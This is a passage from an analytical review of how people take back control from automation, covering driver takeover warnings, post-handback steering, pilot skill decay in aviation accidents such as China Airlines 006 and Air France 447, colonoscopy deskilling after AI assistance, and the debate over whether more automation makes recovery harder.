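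Drivers may not use the time they have to look around. In the Department for Transport experiment, eye tracking showed that drivers rarely checked their mirrors after a takeover request. They looked mainly at the road and the speedometer, and some searched the dashboard for an explanation. They could manage without the mirrors because they only had to slow down for roadworks or speed up as a jam cleared, but they would have needed the mirrors to change lanes.

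### How much warning to give

Earlier warnings give drivers more time to understand the road, but they also make takeovers slower. In the meta-analysis, drivers with a large time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over than drivers with a small one.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from braking research between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with 3 seconds before a collision responds as quickly as possible, while one with 15 seconds can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel. A carmaker that tried to minimise takeover time could therefore discourage drivers from looking around first.

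Drivers also use only part of the extra time before acting. Liang and colleagues include an experiment by Wu's group in which drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds' warning. They took over after averages of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Subtracting these from the time budgets leaves about 0.9, 4.0, 7.5 and 11.9 seconds in which to carry out a manoeuvre. Drivers with the longest warning took a second longer to act than those with the shortest, and had 11 seconds more afterwards. An earlier warning can thus improve the result in two ways, by letting people look before they act and by leaving them time to act gently. (What happens when they have to act abruptly belongs to the next section.)

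How much a longer time budget lengthens takeovers is less certain. A later meta-regression, a method that relates the results of studies to their settings, covered 51 studies and found that takeovers lengthened by only 1.8 per cent for each extra second of time budget. On a 3-second takeover, that is about a twentieth of a second. The analysis also linked urgent requests to slower takeovers and heavy traffic to faster ones, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Comparisons between studies easily go wrong when several settings differ at once, so comparisons within experiments deserve more weight. Those mostly point to a moderate lengthening, though in one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers with 7.5 seconds' warning took over slightly faster than those with 4.5.

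Researchers often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, but they don't agree that this is enough. Recommendations in the studies reviewed by Liang and colleagues range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies use different criteria. One recommends 10 seconds as both safe and efficient. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable time also depends on speed. One group found that 7 seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 kilometres an hour but too long at 80.

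Liang and colleagues propose that cars should set the warning for each driver and situation:

- time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is extra time that allows for errors in the prediction and takes pressure off the driver. One analysis of ten studies found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, and suggests that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because in eight of the ten studies, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tested. The average buffer therefore depends heavily on which budgets they chose to test, and some researchers might have recommended longer budgets if they had tested longer ones.

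Warning drivers too early may also make takeovers worse, because drivers who get a request long before they can see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. They called this a hypothesis in the 2025 preprint of their review, and the published version still gives no figure for where results start to worsen. There is good evidence that drivers benefit from a few seconds more than the bare minimum, but less evidence that long warnings do harm. Any such harm might disappear if the request came with an explanation.

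How far ahead a car can detect an unexpected problem often limits how much warning it can give. At 100 kilometres an hour, a 7-second warning requires the car to detect an obstacle about 190 metres away, and a 20-second warning about 560 metres away. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors, or cars that pass warnings to one another. For a motorway exit on the planned route, the car can give the driver as much notice as they find useful, because the exit's location is available from the start of the journey.

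## Poor control and errors just after the return

A driver who takes the wheel within three seconds may still steer badly for the next thirty seconds, typically correcting late and then overcorrecting. People who take back a task may also focus on one problem while another gets worse, or do something that would have been right a minute earlier but no longer is.

These errors have several possible causes, some of which last longer than others. If the person doesn't know what is going on, they should do better once they have looked around. If they have lost the feel of the controls, a little steering should bring it back, even on an empty road. But if their skill has faded over months or years, neither a longer warning nor a minute of practice will restore it.

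### The first minute at the wheel

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, recorded the first minute after the automation returned control to the driver on a simulated motorway with gentle curves. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers who had used the simulator's automation before. In one drive, the automation repeatedly ran for six minutes and then switched off for one minute of manual driving. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds.

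After both kinds of handback, drivers made few steering corrections for the first 10 seconds, and the car hardly wandered in its lane. Both measures then jumped, and levelled off only 35 to 40 seconds after the handback. Merat and colleagues interpret the low early values as a lag of 10 to 15 seconds before drivers really resumed control. A car that starts in the middle of its lane on a gently curving road needs little steering at first, so the drivers probably steered little until the car had drifted.

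This lag is several times the average takeover time in Zhang's meta-analysis, perhaps partly because nothing on the road forced these drivers to act. Merat and colleagues also describe a small panel that lit up while the automation was on but mention no chime, so some drivers may have been slow to notice that they were back in control.

The eye-tracking data help to distinguish loss of awareness from loss of feel. After the scheduled handbacks, drivers looked fairly steadily at the road from the start, but their steering took as long to settle as it did after the other kind of handback. Looking at the road was therefore not enough to restore normal steering. Loss of feel is a natural explanation, though a driver can also look at the road without taking much in.

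Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers did better when the automation handed back control on schedule than when it did so because they had looked away. The gaze data support this conclusion, since drivers who got control back after looking away took 15 to 20 seconds to return their attention to the road, and then their gaze drifted off again. The steering data are harder to interpret. The difference in how much the car wandered was not statistically significant, and the degrees of freedom suggest that this comparison included only about 20 drivers. Drivers made more small steering corrections after scheduled handbacks, which the researchers took as a sign of better control, but such corrections usually indicate that driving is demanding.

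The comparison also mixes surprise with distraction, because a handback triggered by looking away always happens while the driver is looking away. Returning control at random moments would be a better test of surprise. Like the Iowa experiment, this one had no manual-driving baseline.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2024 simulator study, found that steering settled sooner, with its variability no longer changing significantly about 8 seconds after the takeover. Drivers' skin conductance, a measure of sweating that reflects stress or arousal, was still changing in the last period measured, which began at 12 seconds. The study could not have detected a slow improvement over the next half-minute, so its result conflicts less with the 2014 one than the 8-second figure suggests. The studies it reviewed gave drivers an average of about 6 seconds' warning, and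 drivers given that much could reach the obstacle before their steering had settled.

### Whether drivers avoid the obstacle

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments on how quickly and how well drivers take over. Drivers performed worse if they had been doing something else, especially something that used the same resources as driving, as a phone game uses the eyes and hands. There was weak evidence that drivers performed worse when they had less time to take over. Extra information during the takeover had no effect, at least with the displays researchers had tried.

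The weak result for time budgets may partly reflect what researchers measure. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 studies. All of them reported takeover times, but only nine reported time to collision and eight reported crash rates. If the larger meta-analysis drew on experiments with similar gaps, it could easily have missed a real effect on safety. Soares and colleagues also found lower crash rates in simpler experiments, where drivers had no other task and used a less realistic simulator, so a low crash rate may mean only that the experiment was easy.

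Weaver and DeLucia recommend giving drivers more time to take over while the automation is still driving. This should improve drivers' awareness, since they can study the traffic before they have to deal with it. It would probably help them less in regaining the feel of the controls, because they aren't yet steering.

### Attention fixed on one problem

People who take back one task often have others to do at the same time. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack gave 48 people four simulated flight tasks, one of which was to keep a moving cursor centred with a joystick. In some rounds a computer did the tracking but failed half the time, and the participant had to take over. The experimenters told participants before some rounds that the weather was stormy and tracking came first, and before others that the weather was good and all four tasks mattered equally.

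Participants tracked more accurately in the first two seconds after a failure when they had been told to put tracking first. The benefit was so small that the average error rounds to 0.07 under both instructions. Across the whole experiment, the same instruction led people to miss more gauge changes and radio calls. Putting one task first helps if it is the right one, but someone who has just taken over may not know which to choose.

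On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006 was at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, when the Boeing 747's outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The captain concentrated on the engine and didn't apply the rudder, which pilots normally use to correct this. The autopilot could not work the rudder, so it held the wings level with the other controls until they were almost at their limit. When the autopilot came off, the aircraft rolled over and dived to 9,500 feet before the crew recovered it. All 274 people on board survived, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985*.

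The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) attributes the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It lists over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Kaber and Endsley, who used this accident as an example of hidden feedback, wrote that the pilot did not notice the failing engine. According to the investigators, he paid the engine too much attention and missed the failure's effect on the aircraft's flight.

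The accident shows how a person's action can suit an earlier state of a system but not its current one. With the autopilot on, the aircraft seemed able to stay level by itself. That had been true a few minutes before, but now the autopilot was making a large correction to keep it level, and the correction ended when the autopilot disengaged. The captain needed to know what the autopilot had been doing as well as what the aircraft was doing.

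The claim that a pilot flying by hand would have avoided the dive is an inference. Even if he had felt the aircraft pulling to one side, the engine might have distracted him from the instruments. Fatigue is another possible cause. Code7700's *Case Study China Airlines 006* notes that the investigators discussed jet lag but did not list it as a cause, and expresses some doubt about that decision.

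### The flying skills that fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, and all had learned to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. Only two said they ever practised with both switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without a route from the flight computer.

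The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills. When they flew the arrival without autopilot or flight director, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They strayed from their assigned speed in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

More automation sometimes made pilots' speed control worse. After abandoning a landing, pilots who steered by the flight director while the automatic throttle controlled the thrust strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 with both aids off. Casner and colleagues saw speed errors with the same combination during arrival, and suspected a problem with the automatic throttle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot was off.

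Pilots made more serious errors when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Without the flight computer's navigation, 15 of the 16 pilots could still tune a beacon, and 15 could fly to it. But four read a descent aloud from the chart and then failed to make it, and four did not set the final approach course. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. All but one pilot made at least one of these errors. The pilots remembered how to use the equipment but failed to keep checking where they were and what came next.

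The experimenters then introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally alert the pilots. The table shows how many of the 16 responded in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Went off altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
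| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who had practised responding to puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

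This experiment shows which skills were weak, but not how much they had declined, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe comes closer to measuring decline. In a study reported in 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

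Airline pilots do not stop flying for four months, and could in principle keep their mental flying skills fresh by following what the automation does. To see whether they did, an experimenter asked the 16 pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Its correlation with the number of stall warnings was higher, at 0.76. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose their mental flying skills. That would fit Bainbridge's argument, but some pilots may find it harder to concentrate, which would explain both the mind-wandering and the errors.

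Other evidence goes against the reassuring result for hand-eye skills. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand, and according to its subtitle, automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". The two results may be compatible, because the 2014 experiment counted only large errors, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude or 10 knots from the assigned speed. Pilots could have become noticeably less precise without making errors that large.

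### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 had a fault like the false airspeed readings in the simulator. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, with two copilots at the controls and the captain out of the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a backup mode that does not prevent the aircraft from stalling. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

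The French civil aviation investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) lists the crew's errors in sequence. The copilot flying made inappropriate control inputs that destabilised the flight path. The other copilot was late to notice, and the correction was too small. The crew did not connect the loss of the speed readings with the procedure for it. They did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and never worked out that it had stalled, so they did not take the actions that could have saved it. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, when the aircraft was already stalling.

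The inconsistency in the readings was temporary, but the crew's response to it created a much worse problem, which they failed to diagnose. The pilots in the 2014 experiment also had trouble with false airspeeds, but 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning, which is the right way to begin a recovery. However, they were in a simulator and knew it was a test.

It is harder to say how much automation contributed. All the causes discussed here fit the accident. The copilots had been monitoring the aircraft instead of flying it, the controls responded differently in alternate law, and airline pilots seldom fly by hand at cruising altitude. But a pilot who had been flying by hand would have lost the same speed readings, and other A330 and A340 crews had lost theirs in cruise and landed safely. The accident is evidence that a handback can go very badly, but we can't tell from it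 how much better the same crew would have done without years of automation.

### Doctors working without AI

To measure a loss of skill, researchers need to test the same people before and after automation arrives. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this with 19 experienced doctors in Poland, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system marks possible growths on the screen.

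Four centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

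An observational study like this can show that the same group of doctors found adenomas less often after the AI arrived. It can also adjust for differences that the researchers measured. But it cannot show that the AI caused the fall, because other things changed during the same winter:

- **The number of procedures.** It rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result.
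- **The patients.** Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and older patients have more adenomas. The statistical adjustment only divided patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over. On the other hand, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate.
- **The season.** *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as other possible explanations.

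The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant by itself. A few doctors may therefore account for much of the result.

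Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies done with AI, down from 28.4 per cent without AI a few months earlier. If the AI helped doctors while it was on, and the patients and working conditions stayed the same, the rate should have risen. The drop could be chance, or the doctors may have become less careful even with the AI on. Something unrelated to AI could also have made adenomas rarer or harder to find in the second period.

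In a later trial in Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. But once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, the less experienced group's final rate was about the same as its first.

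The Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill, and for the experienced doctors its confidence interval excludes a fall in the odds as large as the one in the Polish study. But the two studies counted different growths, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase. All the doctors in the trial went through the phases in the same order, so practice over many months could have hidden a small loss.

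Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm may fade once people no longer expect help. If so, "deskilling" would be a misleading word for it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. Those changes affect how carefully doctors look, and they could disappear much faster than a lost skill could return.

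Doctors who learn with AI from the beginning are a separate case, the closest one to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally once they were working independently. Those trained with AI did better, but there were only six doctors in total, so this is weak evidence. The trainees using AI also still handled the endoscope and judged each marked spot themselves, so they got much more practice than an operator who only watches an automated plant.

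## Whether more automation makes the return harder

If people lose track of a task when a machine does it for them, they should be worse off when the machine stops if it had been doing more of the task. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his co-workers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall." In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a computer that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. The more the computer does, the quicker and more accurate the surgeon should be while it works, and the more the surgeon's performance should suffer if it fails.

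"DOA" in that title stands for degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does the same stages of the task more fully, takes on a later stage, or both. A hospital computer that diagnoses a patient and recommends a drug has a higher degree than one that only diagnoses. But some systems can't be ranked, because there is no common scale for adding analysis and deciding together. For example, a computer that makes the whole diagnosis and leaves the treatment to the doctor does more of the analysis but less of the deciding than one that lists possible diagnoses and suggests a drug for each.

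Designers need to know whether more automation makes recovery harder, and also how the difficulty grows as automation increases. If people recovered about equally well from every degree of automation up to a fairly high one, a designer could automate that far and get most of the benefit with little effect on recovery. If every step makes recovery a little worse, the designer has to decide how much routine performance to give up for a safer handback.

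### Ten ways to share a task

Endsley and Kaber looked for such a trade-off in an experiment with 30 university students. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them reach the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students had to plan.

The experiment divided the work between student and computer at ten levels of automation. The student monitored the screen alone at level 1, both monitored it at levels 2 to 9, and the computer monitored it alone at level 10. The table shows who did the other tasks, along with the notable results.

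| Level | Generates options | Chooses | Carries out | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both | Many boxes dealt with |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many boxes dealt with, poor recovery |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both | |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | |
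| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Better understanding |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Few boxes missed |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few boxes missed, better understanding, poor recovery |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |

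Each student did four ten-minute runs. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked questions about the situation.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans themselves and the computer helped carry them out. According to the journal account of the experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they did worse when they and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suspected that joint planning overloaded the students.

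Students recovered worst after levels 3 and 8, taking longer to regain control and then dealing with fewer boxes by hand. At both levels, boxes went into a queue for the computer to work through. Kaber and Endsley think this let students concentrate on future boxes and ignore what was happening at the time.

This does not fit well with the lumberjack effect, because level 3 is near the bottom of the scale and level 8 is near the top. The 1999 account concludes more generally that recovery is harder when people no longer carry out the task themselves. But recovery was not notably poor at levels 9 and 10, where the computer also carried out the whole task. Working ahead of the machine may therefore affect recovery more than how much the machine does.

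The freezes gave a different pattern. Students answered questions about what they saw and what would happen next about equally well at every level. Only their comprehension differed, such as knowing which boxes had priority and which were finished, and it was better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 than at all the others, including manual control. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students having more time to take in the situation when they did not have to make every choice themselves.

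Level 8 therefore produced some of the best understanding but also some of the worst recovery. One reason may be that the questions were about the boxes, not the computer, and a student can know which box matters most without noticing that nothing is eliminating it. The questions also came in separate runs from the failures, so they measured what students understood while the automation worked, not just after it stopped. Good understanding of a task did not guarantee a quick return to it, so a designer who improves a display until users can explain the situation still has to test whether they can take over.

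In Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, by contrast, people who only watched understood less and recovered more slowly. The results may differ because the box task overloaded students working by hand, so automation gave them time to look around. If their job had included other work, they might have spent the time on that instead.

The automation also failed three times in ten minutes, so students had good reason to expect the next failure and could prepare for it. We may learn little from their recovery about how someone would recover when automation fails for the first time in a year.

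### Eighteen experiments put in order

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two co-workers combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes in a usable form, so the team used only the rank order of the conditions. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed. Conditions that did not differ significantly counted as ties.

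The two rankings give a correlation called Kendall's tau, which compares the conditions in pairs:

- tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)

Tau is 1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people recover significantly worse after high automation than after low or medium, which do not differ significantly from each other. More automation goes with worse recovery in two of the three pairs of conditions, and the third pair is a tie. Tau is therefore −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

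Averaging the experiments gave these results:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

The averages are all in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. Of the nine experiments that measured return-to-manual performance, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found essentially no relation, and one found that it improved. The ten-level experiment, one of the three that found essentially no relation, had a tau of 0.025. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that it rose.

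The statistical tests were also one-sided, meaning they tested only for effects in the predicted direction. They gave p-values of 0.031 for return-to-manual performance and 0.049 for awareness. Two-sided tests would roughly double those values, and neither result would then meet the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Ranking can combine a surgeon's errors with a student's reaction times. But it discards the size of every effect, so a delay of one second counts as much as a delay of a minute. It also treats a small experiment that was unlikely to detect anything as evidence of a tie, which can hide real losses in performance. An experiment with two conditions can score only −1, 0 or 1, yet it counts as much in the average as an experiment with ten. A tau of −0.337 therefore shows the overall direction of the results, but not how much performance a designer would lose by automating another stage.

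Some of the rankings are doubtful too. According to the meta-analysis, all of its experiments compared systems with a clear order. But in the ten-level experiment, the computer at level 3 did less of the planning than at level 4 but more of the carrying out. The meta-analysis also reports that workload rose steeply with automation in that experiment, while *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports lower workload when the computer took over the choosing.

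The meta-analysis then looked for a point at which the negative effects of automation rise sharply, and found one between analysing information and choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The proposed reason is the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris suspected in 1995.

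The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments had measured return-to-manual performance. The same research group ran both, and it overlaps with the team behind the meta-analysis. The analysts also looked for the boundary after seeing the results. The boundary is plausible but needs a separate test, especially since the ten-level experiment found a different pattern. In that experiment, people had better understanding when the computer chose, and they recovered worst after queuing.

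The meta-analysis advises keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad handback would be serious. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* similarly recommends that pilots keep final control over releasing a weapon. This seems sensible for decisions that a person may suddenly have to make alone. The meta-analysis also concludes that every degree of automation has some drawback, contrary to the earlier hope that a medium degree would be best. Rank correlations can't settle that question, because performance that stays level and then drops suddenly can produce a similar tau to performance that declines steadily.

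### Licensed operators in a simulated plant

Most people in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that results from tasks a student can learn in a few hours may not apply to a nuclear plant or an airliner. The four experiments that used other participants show little sign of a trade-off.

They are not much evidence against one either. Only one of the four, Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance. Controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14), so the two were ranked as tied. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that there was hardly any evidence about professionals, which is a fair criticism of a general law, but they did not show that professionals are immune.

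Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) doubt that complex systems have a meaningful degree of automation at all. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they describe trying to check how a team of experts had classified six scenarios in a plant simulator. They counted how many automatic devices were working, how long each was active and how often operators replaced one by hand. Depending on how they combined these measures, they could justify almost any classification. Several airlines had similar trouble with policies that arranged autopilot features in strict levels, because pilots combine the features in ways that don't follow a single order.

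This makes it difficult to use a plant's overall level of automation to predict how hard it will be for a person to take back a task. It is less of a problem in experiments that compare versions of one system, because it is often clear which version automates more.

Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence comes from an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight crews followed operating procedures by hand or with one of three versions of a computer system that did increasing amounts of the work.

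In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves, and one valve stuck open. The automation then could not continue because the conditions for the next step were not met. The crew were supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. Later, a fault elsewhere and then an automatic reactor shutdown activated the pressure relief system again, and each time the crew had to deal with the stuck valve.

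More automation did not significantly change how quickly or how well the crews responded, or their workload. Their awareness scores rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Two other simulator studies that Jamieson and Skraaning describe also found no harm from automation, but both are weak evidence. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on the response to failures. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and judging by the degrees of freedom, there were probably only six participants. In the other, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with the failures. That study did not vary how much the automation did.

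### Whether the valve test was fair

Wickens's group replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test. Their main objection is that the valve failed, not the procedure system. A system that helps people manage faults should help more if it does more, as long as it keeps working. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters should have made the system disappear or give wrong advice.

This objection is only partly right. The crews had to act because the automation could not continue, which is a common way for people to get a task back. For example, a driver has to take over when a car stops driving itself at roadworks, even though the car has not broken down. But the experiment can't show what would have happened if the system had wrongly indicated that the valve was closed. Crews that rely on a system to carry out and check each step might be especially vulnerable to that kind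 of error.

The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of several process parameters, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators also gave their ratings after they had had time to work out what had gone wrong. Their scores are therefore a poor measure of what they knew when the valve stuck, and the rise in awareness is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. The meta-analysis also measured awareness loosely, because it counted some operators' errors as signs that they had lost it.

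Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to show a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 0.94, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This makes a large harmful effect unlikely in that setting, though the analysis could have missed a smaller one.

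The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether there was a trade-off between that and performance after a handback. For judging the effect of a handback alone, this matters less than the repetition in the experiment. Each crew faced a stuck valve in every scenario, so after the first they had reason to expect another. They had not simply memorised the solution, though, because some crews never found it and others found it late.

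The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Wickens and colleagues say the experimenters should have given these ratings more weight. The operators knew the work well and may have noticed difficulties that didn't show up in the performance scores. But they may also have disliked an unfamiliar system, and people can misjudge their own awareness, as the viewers in Lu's motorway experiment did.

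Other research on nuclear procedures does not settle the argument. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that high automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness, as the lumberjack effect predicts. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* compared a system that needed the operator's consent with one that went ahead unless the operator objected. With the more automated version, people responded faster on a second task, which suggests a lighter workload, but their own ratings and heart rates suggested a heavier one.

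The evidence favors Wickens's view that more automation can make a handback harder, but it comes mostly from simple tasks and inexperienced people. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that this is not a dependable rule for trained crews, and that a designer can't calculate how hard a handback will be from the degree of automation alone. Their experiment does not show that the difficulty disappears with expertise. To test that, researchers would need to study professionals who had used a reliable system for weeks before it failed once, without warning.

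### What counts as a failure

The argument about the valve grew into a wider exchange in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Experiments often use a sudden, unexplained loss of the automation. In real accidents, the automation may be working as designed but acting on a faulty sensor reading, operating outside the conditions it was built for, or hiding a problem by compensating for it.

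Some replies went further. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that researchers should focus on how well the interface shows people what the automation is doing, because accidents also happen when the automation performs as designed. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures within systems of several people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the limits of the concept as the boundaries of the system expand. If they expand far enough, almost any accident counts as an automation failure, and the term no longer helps researchers design experiments.

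The kind of failure determines what state a task is in when a person takes it back. An autopilot that loses power in calm air leaves the pilot with an aircraft flying straight and level, but one that has been compensating for a failed engine, as on China Airlines 006, leaves the pilot with an aircraft that is about to roll. More automation may do the most harm in the second case, because a more capable system can hide a growing problem for longer.

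Experiments that rank systems by degree of automation do not test that prediction. A better design would vary both the degree of automation and the kind of failure, so that some people took over after a clean disconnection and others after the automation had masked a fault. If more automation made recovery worse mainly after masked faults, designers could prevent much of the difficulty by displaying how much the automation was doing to keep things normal, without making it do less.

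## How often and how suddenly control changes hands

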